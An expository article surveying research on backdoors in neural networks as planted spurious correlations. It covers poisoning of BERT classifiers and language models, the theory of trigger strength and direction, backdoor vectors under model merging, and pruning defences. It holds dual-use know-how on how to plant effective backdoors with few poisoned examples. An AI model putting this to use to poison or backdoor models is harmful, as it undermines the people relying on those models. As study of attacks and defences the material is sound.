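# Spurious correlations spread across neural network weights and the persistence of backdoors

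## Backdoors as planted spurious correlations

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that makes it give an output an attacker chose when a particular pattern appears in the input. On every other input, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant the rule through the training data, though some alter the finished model directly. Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository or trains one on web text can end up with a backdoor without noticing, because ordinary tests don't include the pattern.

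He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, planted a backdoor in a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They started with 67,349 labelled sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They inserted rare, meaningless letter strings such as "mb" into a fifth of the training set and labelled those sentences "negative" regardless of what the reviewer had written. Then they trained BERT, a small language model from Google, on the result. This classifier labelled 92.5% of untouched test sentences correctly, compared with 92.4% for one trained on the original data. But when He and colleagues inserted the strings into positive test sentences, the backdoored classifier labelled all of them negative.

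The letter string is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. In images, a trigger is often a small patch of pixels. In text, it can also be a phrase or a style of sentence. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output (100% in this case), and clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger (92.5%). An attacker needs a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy.

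An attack success rate also needs a baseline. The classifier with no backdoor mislabeled 9% of the triggered positive sentences as negative, so a rate of 9% on this test means that no backdoor is working. On a data set of offensive language, the baseline for the same kind of trigger was about 33%.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

He and colleagues trained both classifiers in the same way. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels, and the network can use any feature that helps. A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and a label that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. In the altered reviews, the string "mb" appears with the label "negative" but has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion of the film.

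Such links are common even without an attacker. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. Image classifiers that usually recognize cows well can fail when the cow stands on a beach, because most photographs of cows show grass. A pneumonia detector did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

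Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut in the data from the rule that the network learns. A spurious correlation is a property of a data set, and it becomes a shortcut only if a trained model uses it to predict. A backdoor is a shortcut that somebody planted on purpose.

Deciding which correlations are spurious is harder than the cow example suggests. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest possible position for language tasks, that no single feature should carry any information about the label on its own. With two labels, this means $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$. Even "amazing" should not count as evidence of a positive review, since a competent reader knows that it also appears in sarcasm and after a negation.

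Real data sets do not look like this, and Gardner and colleagues give a simple model of why. Suppose that whoever collects the reviews throws out a negative one containing "amazing" with probability $r$, and draws again. Among the reviews with that word, the probability of a positive label becomes

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

The probability is one half with no bias, two thirds at $r = 0.5$, and one at $r = 1$. The formula does not include the size of the data set, so collecting more reviews in the same way will not remove the correlation. An attacker who gives every triggered sentence the same label gets the $r = 1$ result directly.

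The strict view has critics. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that nearly every input feature will correlate with the label to some degree, so domain knowledge is needed to tell which correlations threaten a model's reliability. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the correct label depends on some of these features. For example, removing "not" from "not good" changes the correct label. This objection seems fair in general, but it does not apply to the backdoor in the review classifier. Adding "mb" to a review never changes the correct label, so the string is spurious by any definition.

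### What sets a planted trigger apart

A natural shortcut and a backdoor both arise when a feature predicts the label in training and the network comes to rely on it. The two usually differ in how strong the correlation is, how often the feature occurs in clean data, and whether anyone intended the correlation.

The strength is measurable. For a word $a$ that occurs in $n$ training examples, He and colleagues, following Gardner and colleagues, compute

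$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1 - p(y))/n}},$$

where $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the share of those examples with label $y$ and $p(y)$ is the share of that label in the whole data set. With balanced labels, a word that occurs 400 times and goes with "positive" 70% of the time scores 8. A trigger that occurs 400 times, always with one label, scores 20. In the poisoned data sets the inserted triggers stood far outside the distribution of all other words. When He and colleagues deleted every training sentence containing such an outlier and trained again, the attack success rate on the film reviews fell to about 9%, which is the floor. So the correlation in the data accounts for the whole effect, at least for triggers of this kind.

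Partial cleaning can leave a backdoor intact. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the attack used a sentence structure as its trigger. The filter caught about 92% of the poisoned articles, but the rest, roughly 2% of the training data, were enough to keep the attack success rate at 99.5%.

Far smaller amounts can be enough. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class and left the labels correct. With a pattern of random noise, one to three such images among 50,000 or more measurably shifted the network towards that class whenever the pattern appeared. Accuracy dropped on images with the pattern but barely changed on clean images. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that attacks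 depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Across models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads).

Backdoors are hard to notice because their triggers are usually rare in clean data. Ordinary reviews almost never contain "mb", so clean accuracy does not reveal the rule, whereas a cow on a beach will eventually appear in someone's photographs. Triggers do not have to be rare, though. He et al. repeated the review experiment with common words as triggers and still got an attack success rate of 99.1%, with clean accuracy at 91.9%.

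The remaining difference is intent, which is a fact about the attacker and need not correspond to anything in the network. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted pictures of hats onto photographs of cats in a training set without changing any labels. Afterwards, a hat in a photograph pushed the classifier towards "cat". They also showed that a tennis ball works as a trigger on a classifier trained on unmodified data, simply because of what the photographs in the "tennis ball" class look like. They conclude that without assumptions about the data, no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. The filter of He and colleagues assumes that triggers correlate with their label far more strongly than ordinary words do, and it works where that holds.

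*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts to most known kinds of planted backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) finds these natural backdoors in models that read program code and traces them to tokens that happen to correlate with a label. If planted backdoors and ordinary shortcuts are the same sort of object once training is over, then experiments on one can tell us something about the persistence of the other.

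### Weights, base models and merging

Whether a backdoor lasts depends on how the network stores it. A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what output the network produces for a given input. Most developers fine-tune a base model instead of training a large network from scratch. They take a model that somebody has already trained on broad data and train it further on a smaller data set for a particular task.

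Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the change that fine-tuning makes a name. With $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the weights of the base model and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the weights after fine-tuning, the task vector is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}},$$

one number for each weight. Adding $\tau$ to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it pushes behaviour the other way. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and saw the share of toxic outputs fall from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

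Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, applied the same subtraction to backdoors. Their backdoor vector is the weights of a backdoored fine-tuned model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, $b = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$. It follows that the task vector of a backdoored model splits in two:

$$\theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{pre}} = (\theta_{\text{clean}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) + b.$$

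*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) bases its account of backdoors in merged models on this kind of split. The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't guarantee that $b$ isolates the backdoor. Two fine-tuning runs on the same task never produce exactly the same weights, so $b$ also contains some accidental difference between the runs. If the backdoor was already in the base model, the subtraction removes it from $b$ entirely.

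Merging means building one model from the weights of several. Developers do it to combine skills from different tasks, or to get a more reliable model for a single task. The simplest form is weight averaging, in which each weight of the merged model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the $n$ original models. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested weight averaging as a defence against backdoors in *Here's a Free Lunch*.

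### Two meanings of "shared"

A "shared" correlation can mean two unrelated things. The correlation can be spread, meaning that many weights of one network store it together, or held in common, meaning that several networks have learned it, whether or not they store it in the same weights. For example, a backdoor can be spread over millions of weights in only one model, or held in common by five models that each store it in a handful of weights.

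A backdoor is harder to remove from a network when it is spread across many weights. If ten weights held it, resetting those ten would be enough. In experiments with small language models and a synthetic task, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found readable traces of the trigger in the early layers. But restoring the base values of every weight the method had read still left the attack success rate at 0.97.

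Holding in common matters when models are merged, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose $n$ models come from the same base model, with clean task vectors $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, and one of them also carries a backdoor vector $b$. Averaging gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \tau_k + \frac{1}{n}\,b.$$

With ten models, averaging leaves a tenth of the backdoor vector. If all ten carry the same $b$, the last term is $b$, so averaging does not dilute the backdoor. If the models have the same trigger and target output but store the rule differently, the result falls between these two cases and depends on how closely their backdoor vectors align. These fractions cannot be read directly as attack success rates, because networks are not linear and a tenth of the vector need not produce a tenth of the effect.

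By the same arithmetic, natural shortcuts should often survive averaging better than planted ones. Ten models fine-tuned on photographs of cows will probably all have learned to associate grass with cows, while an attacker may have planted a backdoor in only one of them. But attackers can also compromise several models. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of collusion, where some of the models to be merged carry the same backdoor.

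### What can happen to a backdoor after training

Merging is one of three operations that a backdoored model may undergo after training. Another is retraining, in particular clean fine-tuning, which is further training on data without the trigger. The model's owner may do this as a defence, or to adapt the model to a new task without suspecting a backdoor. Because the trigger never appears in clean data, fine-tuning never directly penalises the backdoor's output. It can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of changes it makes for other reasons.

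Direct editing changes the weights by calculation or replacement, without a new round of training. A defender can subtract a backdoor vector, reset chosen weights to their base values, or swap whole modules between models. (Ilharco and colleagues use "editing" for any change after pretraining, fine-tuning included; the narrower sense is more useful here.)

Persistence is the survival of a backdoor through any of these operations. Measuring it requires both numbers from the review classifier, attack success rate and clean accuracy, because a defender can always lower the attack success rate by wrecking the network. The clean accuracy a defender must give up depends on entanglement, the degree to which changing the backdoor's weights or features also changes behaviour on the clean task. A backdoor spread over many weights can still be removed with little loss of clean accuracy if the clean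 task depends little on what those weights encode about the trigger.

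## How training writes a trigger into the weights

Li and colleagues work out how changes to separate weights in a two-layer network combine into a response when the trigger appears, which a backdoor vector alone doesn't explain. This analysis is the groundwork for their defence.

The first layer is a matrix of weights, $W_1$, which combines the numbers in the input $x$ into intermediate values called hidden units. The second matrix, $W_2$, combines the hidden units into the output. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to the hidden units. Without it, the output is just the product $W_2 W_1 x$.

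Fine-tuning on poisoned data changes the two matrices by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$. Multiplying out the new network gives

$$(W_2 + \Delta W_2)(W_1 + \Delta W_1)\,x = (S + B)\,x,$$

$$S = W_2 W_1, \qquad B = W_2\,\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2\,W_1 + \Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1.$$

$S$ is what the base model already computed, which Li and colleagues call the semantic part, and $B$ is the backdoor part. In the first term of $B$, $W_2\,\Delta W_1$, the changed first layer feeds the trigger into hidden units that the old second layer already used. In $\Delta W_2\,W_1$, the changed second layer uses information about the trigger that the old first layer already passed on. The response to one trigger is therefore a sum of contributions from both layers.

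The last term, $\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1$, is the product of the two changes. Li and colleagues report that it is typically much smaller than the other two terms, and they drop it from their analysis. This makes sense if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. For example, if each change is a tenth of the size of the original weights, the first two terms are each roughly a tenth of the size of $S$, and the last is roughly a hundredth.

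If fine-tuning also teaches a clean task, $B$ contains that too. Starting the expansion from a clean fine-tuned model mostly avoids this, because $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$ then make up the backdoor vector.

The same multiplication works for deeper linear networks. With twelve layers, it gives twelve terms in which only one layer has changed and 4,083 in which two or more have.

### An example with two inputs

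An invented network, which doesn't come from any of the papers, makes the terms concrete. Its input is a pair of numbers $(s, t)$. The first carries the signal, for instance how positive a film review is. The second is 0 on clean inputs and 3 when the trigger is present. The predicted label is the sign of the output. The base network has

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

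so hidden unit 1 holds $s$, hidden unit 2 holds $t$, and the output is $s$.

Suppose that fine-tuning adds 0.5 to the weight from $t$ to hidden unit 1, and 0.5 to the output weight of hidden unit 2:

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $W_2\,\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2\,W_1$ equal $(0,\ 0.5)$, and the last term is exactly zero. So $B = (0,\ 1)$ and the output becomes $s + t$. Clean outputs do not change, because $t = 0$ without the trigger. A review with $s = -1$ still gets $-1$, but adding the trigger raises its output to $+2$, which flips the label.

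Each layer supplies 1.5 of the total push of 3. Restoring only one layer to its base values leaves this review at $-1 + 1.5 = +0.5$, so the label still flips. A review with $s = -2$ would end up at $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$ and be labeled negative again. Removing half of this backdoor therefore disables it for some inputs but not others.

The split is equal because gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the error. On a triggered input, raising the weight from $t$ to hidden unit 1 by a small amount $\delta$ raises the output by $3\delta$. Raising the output weight of hidden unit 2 by $\delta$ does the same, since that unit holds $t$. The first training step on triggered inputs therefore changes both weights equally. On a clean input, neither weight affects the output of the base network, so clean examples do not counteract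 the change.

Other weights could produce the same function. For example, a single new weight of 1 from $t$ to hidden unit 1 would also give $s + t$, with the whole backdoor in the first layer. The two networks have identical outputs, so testing a model's outputs cannot reveal how its backdoor is stored.

The last term matters when both changes lie on the same path. If fine-tuning had also added 0.5 to the weight from $t$ to hidden unit 2, that term would contribute 0.25 and the output would be $s + 1.25t$.

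With a nonlinear function between the layers, the split into $S$ and $B$ is only approximate. ReLU, a common choice, passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero, so a trigger can switch on a unit that clean inputs leave off. Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 two-layer networks, both linear and nonlinear, and found that the outputs stayed close to those of the semantic part. This is weak evidence about trained models because they drew both parts at random and made the backdoor part a tenth the size of the semantic part.

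### Why the clean task barely changes

In the example, the backdoor has no effect on clean inputs because $Bx = 0$ for every clean $x$. Real data rarely satisfy this exactly, but they often come close in high dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular (orthogonal). In $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so the typical cosine is 0.018, which corresponds to an angle about one degree away from a right angle.

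A trigger unrelated to the task should therefore be nearly orthogonal to the direction that separates the classes. Experiments have measured a similar orthogonality between the backdoor and clean-task gradients. Three recent theory papers start from some version of the trigger's near-orthogonality but differ in how much of it they assume.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) make the weakest assumption about the attacker in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They prove that one poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor. According to them, earlier proofs needed either many poisoned examples or an attacker who knew the entire clean data set. Their attacker knows only general facts, such as the number of training examples, the maximum length of an input vector and the training method.

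Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of $f^\top x$ for a weight vector $f$. Training penalises examples that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right, and it also penalises large weights. Setting the gradient of this loss to zero shows that the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training examples,

$$f = C \sum_i a_i\, y_i\, x_i, \qquad 0 \le a_i \le 1,$$

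where $y_i = \pm 1$ is the label of example $x_i$ and $C$ sets the balance between the two penalties. An example with $a_i > 0$ adds a component in its own direction to $f$. Other examples can cancel this component only to the extent that they point along the same line.

Peinemann and colleagues pick the poisoned example's direction at random and bound the probability that all the clean examples are nearly perpendicular to it, so they don't need to assume exact orthogonality. Their main theorem for linear classifiers is that, with high probability, the trained classifier gives the attacker's label to every triggered input. They prove a similar result for multilayer ReLU networks if the layers are wide enough and the attacker also knows a bound on how quickly the output changes near the poisoned example.

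How much poisoning harms performance on clean data depends on how much those data vary along the poisoned direction. If they have zero mean and variance in that direction, the poisoned and clean linear models give identical outputs on clean inputs, as in the $(s, t)$ example. Otherwise, the difference in expected error on clean data shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

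Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven data sets, including tables of numbers, handwritten digits and photographs. They report attack success rates of 100% with no observable loss on the clean task. The proof can require an example far outside the range of the clean data, which a simple check for outliers might catch, but the experiments needed a far less extreme one. The paper explicitly leaves detection aside, so it establishes that one example can leave a lasting component in the weights, but not that a careful developer would let that example through.

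### Stronger triggers need smaller weights

The poisoned example in this proof has to be large, but *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stronger trigger during training does not always give a stronger backdoor if the trigger used at test time stays the same.

The analysis uses linear models trained on two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The attack relabels a fraction of the negative examples as positive and shifts them by $\alpha v$, where $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\alpha$ is its strength during training. The number of examples is comparable to the number of input dimensions, so the learned weights contain a lot of noise.

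Two numbers then determine how the trained weights $\theta$ behave. The clean alignment $\theta^\top \mu$ measures how much the model relies on the signal, and the trigger alignment $\theta^\top v$ measures how much it relies on the trigger. With $\sigma^2 = \theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta$ for the variance of the output, and $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$,

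$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,\theta^\top v - \theta^\top \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger is almost orthogonal to $\mu$, and also to the directions that correlations in the data link to it ($\Sigma\mu$, $\Sigma^2\mu$ and so on). They argue that small patches usually satisfy this, since nobody designs them to resemble a class. For a model trained with squared error, the trigger alignment is then approximately

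$$\theta^\top v \approx \frac{a\,\alpha}{b + c\,\alpha^2}$$

with positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. It rises at first, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{b/c}$ and then falls towards zero. They also prove that a finite peak exists for a broad class of other losses, including the logistic loss common in classification.

The fall occurs because a stronger training trigger requires a smaller weight. Suppose the model must raise its output by 2 on the poisoned examples. If the trigger shifts those inputs by 4, the weight along the trigger direction must be 0.5. If it shifts them by 40, a weight of 0.05 is enough. With a weight of 0.05, a test-time trigger that shifts inputs by 4 raises the output by only 0.2.

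Clean alignment, by contrast, rises with the training strength. With a weak trigger, the poisoned examples are almost the same as mislabeled negative examples, and the model can fit them only by relying less on the signal. A strong trigger gives the model another way to fit them. Flynn and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the model converges to the one that training without the poisoned examples would have produced.

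Whether clean accuracy also rises depends on the amount of data. In the noise-free case, a larger clean alignment doesn't improve accuracy once the trigger alignment is negligible, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change any prediction. With limited data, the learned weights also contain noise, and a larger clean alignment reduces the relative effect of that noise on the output. By one calculation for two classes of CIFAR-10, this noise makes up about 20% of the variance of the output, while the trigger contributes less than half a percent.

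The third result is that, for squared error, the best trigger of a given strength lies along the direction in which the clean data vary least. The $(s, t)$ example shows why. Suppose that $s$ is always 1 or $-1$, and that $t$ on clean inputs varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, instead of always being 0. The backdoored output $s + t$ would then have the wrong sign on 16% of clean inputs, so training would tend to shrink the weight on $t$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, there would be practically no such errors.

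Flynn and colleagues checked these results on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles, with a poisoning share of 5% and a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner. Over 25 runs of logistic regression, clean accuracy rose with training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined, close to the theoretical curves. A ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, also showed all three patterns. The theorems do not cover such networks, and this check used only one pair of classes, so the results for deep networks are promising but do not establish a general rule.

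### Units that respond only to the trigger

Deep networks can also do something that linear models can't, which is to build a new feature for the trigger. The smallest model with this ability is probably the one that Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solve exactly. It has a single quadratic unit:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The vector $u$ is the direction the unit responds to, and $\beta$ is the strength of the unit's effect on the output. The data are again two clouds of points with the same covariance. This time the attack adds the trigger to a share $\pi$ of the positive class and relabels those points as negative.

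Training on clean data gives $\beta = 0$, so the unit is switched off. If its direction matches the trigger, and the trigger is orthogonal to the signal once distances are measured in units of the data's own variation, a small share of poisoned examples gives

$$\beta \approx -\pi\,\frac{1 + 2S^2}{2(1 + S^2)}\,A^2.$$

$S$ is now the distance of each class centre from the origin, and $A$ is the size of the trigger's shift, both in those units. The poisoned examples have created a trigger detector. Its output on a triggered input and $\beta$ both grow with $A^2$, so the total push is proportional to $\pi A^4$, compared with $\pi A^2$ in a linear model.

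For strong triggers, an attacker who poisons one hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times stronger to keep the same attack success rate in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger in the model with the quadratic unit. This is the paper's main theorem, written as $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$ for the linear model and $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$ for the model with the quadratic unit.

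In both cases clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, which is negligible for small shares. The proof shows that this is partly because the poisoned examples lower accuracy on one class and raise it on the other by the same amount, to first order, so the changes cancel in the average. With $S = 1.5$, where clean accuracy is about 93%, poisoning 1% of the positive class moves each class by roughly 0.3 percentage points in opposite directions. A defender who checked each class separately could in principle detect these shifts, although 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

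Seddik and Seddik fix the unit's direction $u$ in their theorem rather than learn it. To check this simplification, they trained all the parameters together. The learned direction had an overlap with the ideal one of 0.95 for a moderate trigger and 0.64 for a very strong one, and both are high enough for the detector to work.

On synthetic data with 1% poisoning and a trigger of strength 5, the attack success rate was 70% with the quadratic unit and 33% without it, and clean accuracy was 93% in both cases. The reported gap was even larger for handwritten digits, at 97% against 15% with a trigger of strength 1. This result is harder to interpret because the two models also differed in clean accuracy (97% against 85%), which the theory doesn't predict. The experiments that test the exponents drew their points from normal distributions matched to the image data sets, not from the images themselves,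 so they confirm the calculation for finite samples but provide little evidence about real images. However, a separate comparison of networks trained with and without feature learning supports the same conclusion.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a counterpart to the finding that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes. That comparison seems too strong. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the data set grows a thousandfold, the trigger must still be 5.6 times stronger under their own law, whereas the attacks on language models did not need stronger triggers. Feature learning makes small shares of poison more effective, but the share still matters in this model.

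The paper's results also differ from those of Flynn and colleagues in that the attack success rate never declines as the trigger gets stronger. It levels off, at 98.5% for $S = 1.5$ and very small shares of poison. The results differ because Flynn and colleagues hold the test-time trigger fixed, while Seddik and Seddik strengthen it along with the training trigger. Multiplying the trigger alignment above by $\alpha$ gives $a\alpha^2/(b + c\alpha^2)$, which also levels off.

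The two papers disagree in their wording about the best direction for a trigger. Seddik and Seddik write that a trigger is easier to implant where the data vary more, but their formula implies the opposite, because a shift of a given size is larger relative to the data's variation where the data vary less. On that reading, low-variance directions are best in both papers.

### When the trigger overlaps with the signal

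Suppose the trigger in the two-input example added 3 to $s$ instead of $t$. The base network would then give $+2$ for a review with $s = -1$ before any fine-tuning. The "trigger" would be evidence of a kind the network had learned to use from clean data, perhaps correctly.

Seddik and Seddik have an exact expression for this case. With no poisoned examples at all, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label is

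$$\Phi(-S - A\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between signal and trigger, again in units of the data's variation. Take $S = 1.5$ and $A = 5$. An orthogonal trigger gives a baseline of 6.7%, which is the ordinary error rate. With $\rho = -0.5$, so that the trigger points partly towards the target class, the baseline is 84%. With $\rho = 0.5$ it is about 0.003%, because the trigger moves inputs deeper into their own class. Seddik and Seddik do not count the high baseline as a backdoor, and they state their laws for the required trigger strength only for $\rho = 0$. The result that overall clean accuracy barely changes holds for any angle.

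For squared error, Flynn and colleagues also give exact formulas that allow the trigger and signal to overlap. The peak at a finite training strength remains for any overlap, as long as the two are not parallel. They prove the steady rise in clean alignment only for zero overlap, and it can fail otherwise. Their formula implies that if the trigger points partly away from the target class, clean alignment at first falls as the training trigger gets stronger.

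In the setting with one poisoned example, if clean examples overlap with it, they can cancel more of the component it adds to the weights, so the guarantee of Peinemann and colleagues requires a larger poisoned example. The poisoned and clean models also no longer give identical outputs on clean inputs, although the bound on the difference still shrinks as the data set grows.

Overlap also entangles the backdoor with the clean task. When clean inputs contain some of the trigger's direction, clean examples produce gradients on the weights that hold the backdoor, so further training can change those weights directly. When the trigger is orthogonal, like $t$, clean data can't be used to identify those weights.

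## Whether a backdoor sits in a few weights or in many

Li and colleagues developed their two-layer analysis for a defence that depends on where a backdoor is stored. They write that shortcuts usually sit in specific modules of a network, such as a single weight matrix in one layer, and are rarely in the same place in different backdoored models. If so, replacing the right module would remove the backdoor. Measurements support both their claim and the opposing one, that a backdoor is spread over most of the weights, which would make any small replacement useless.

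### How dense a backdoor vector is

The evidence for spread comes from Pawlak and colleagues, who computed the Hoyer sparsity of their backdoor vectors. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, this is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ is the ordinary length. $H$ is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry differs from zero. If a share $f$ of the entries have equal size and the rest are zero, $H$ is approximately $1 - \sqrt{f}$ for large $d$.

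Pawlak and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that the backdoor vectors were about as dense as the ordinary task vectors, measured by sparsity. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the task vector had a sparsity of 0.327, and the backdoor vectors of two different attacks had sparsities of 0.333 and 0.330. On two other data sets, the backdoor and task sparsities differed by at most about 0.007. A vector would have a sparsity of 0.333 if 44% of its entries had equal size and the rest were zero, and 0.327 if that share were 45%.

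This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a backdoor vector also contains the accidental difference between two fine-tuning runs. That difference is probably dense as well, and it could hide a backdoor that changed only a few weights. The published comparison doesn't include the sparsity of the difference between two clean runs, which would be a useful baseline.

Hoyer sparsity also depends only on the size of the changes, not on their effect. Pawlak and colleagues combined several backdoor vectors into a sparser one, with $H$ around 0.55, that still carried the backdoor. Many of the small changes in an ordinary backdoor vector are therefore probably unnecessary.

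### Pruning curves

Pruning tests the effects of units directly by removing them from a trained network, usually by setting their outputs to zero. An experimenter runs the network on a set of inputs, records each unit's average activity, and uses these averages to rank the units. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has only clean inputs, and starts by removing the units least active on them, since a unit that responds only to the trigger will be inactive on clean inputs. Someone who knows the trigger can start with the units whose activity it raises most. After each removal, the experimenter measures clean accuracy and attack success rate again. The pruning curve plots both against the share of units removed.

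Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, plotted clean accuracy and attack success as they pruned three backdoored networks that recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They removed units only from the last convolutional layer, where each unit is a filter applied across the whole input, starting with those least active on clean inputs. At first, neither clean accuracy nor attack success changed, because the removed units responded to neither clean nor backdoored inputs. Then attack success collapsed while clean accuracy held up, and clean accuracy fell only after that.

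The attack success rate fell sharply after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's units. When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by 4%, the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic sign recognition.

Many of the units removed before the collapse contributed nothing to either behaviour, so the 68% figure doesn't measure how much of the layer the backdoors occupied. The steepness of the drop suggests that the trigger's signal passed through a fairly small group of units. But the curve covers only one layer near the output, so it can't show how many weights in earlier layers helped to detect the trigger.

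A backdoor can also use the same units as the clean task. Liu and colleagues produced networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same units. Pruning the face recognition network reduced its accuracy on clean inputs to below 23% before disabling the backdoor.

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) changed the weights of every unit, within a small fixed limit, to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down more easily than clean ones, and most of their errors went to the attacker's label even though no trigger was present. Wu and Wang then used 500 clean images to search for the units whose removal made the network resistant to such changes.

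In one ResNet-18, removing 233 of 4,810 units lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.46%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.4%. Which units were removed mattered more than how many, since a different setting of the same method removed 296 units and left the attack success rate at 31%. The 233 units are only about 5% of the total, but they would hold about half a million weights if they were of average size, because the network has about 11 million weights, or roughly 2,300 per unit.

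The result also depends on which layer one prunes. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two units from the second layer lowered the attack success rate to 0.43%, with clean accuracy at 99.0%. Removing 150 units from a later layer left the attack success rate at 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.5%. An experimenter who pruned only the later layer would have concluded that the backdoor was widely spread.

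### Few units, many layers

An experiment on memorized labels shows how memorization can look both localized and spread across a network. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 a random wrong label and trained networks until they reproduced nearly all of these labels. Each wrong label is like a backdoor that works on only one image.

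They then reset one layer of a nine-layer ResNet to its random starting values, froze the others, and retrained that layer on the correctly labelled images alone. For most layers, the network went back to giving the mislabelled images their wrong labels, with nearly 100% agreement, although the retrained layer had never seen them. The other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels. (The test works in only one direction. If the wrong labels don't come back, the layer may have been essential, or retraining may simply have found a different solution.)

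Maini and colleagues removed units one at a time from anywhere in the network, always choosing the one that mattered most for a given image. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The units critical to a memorized label were few, but they were scattered over several layers.

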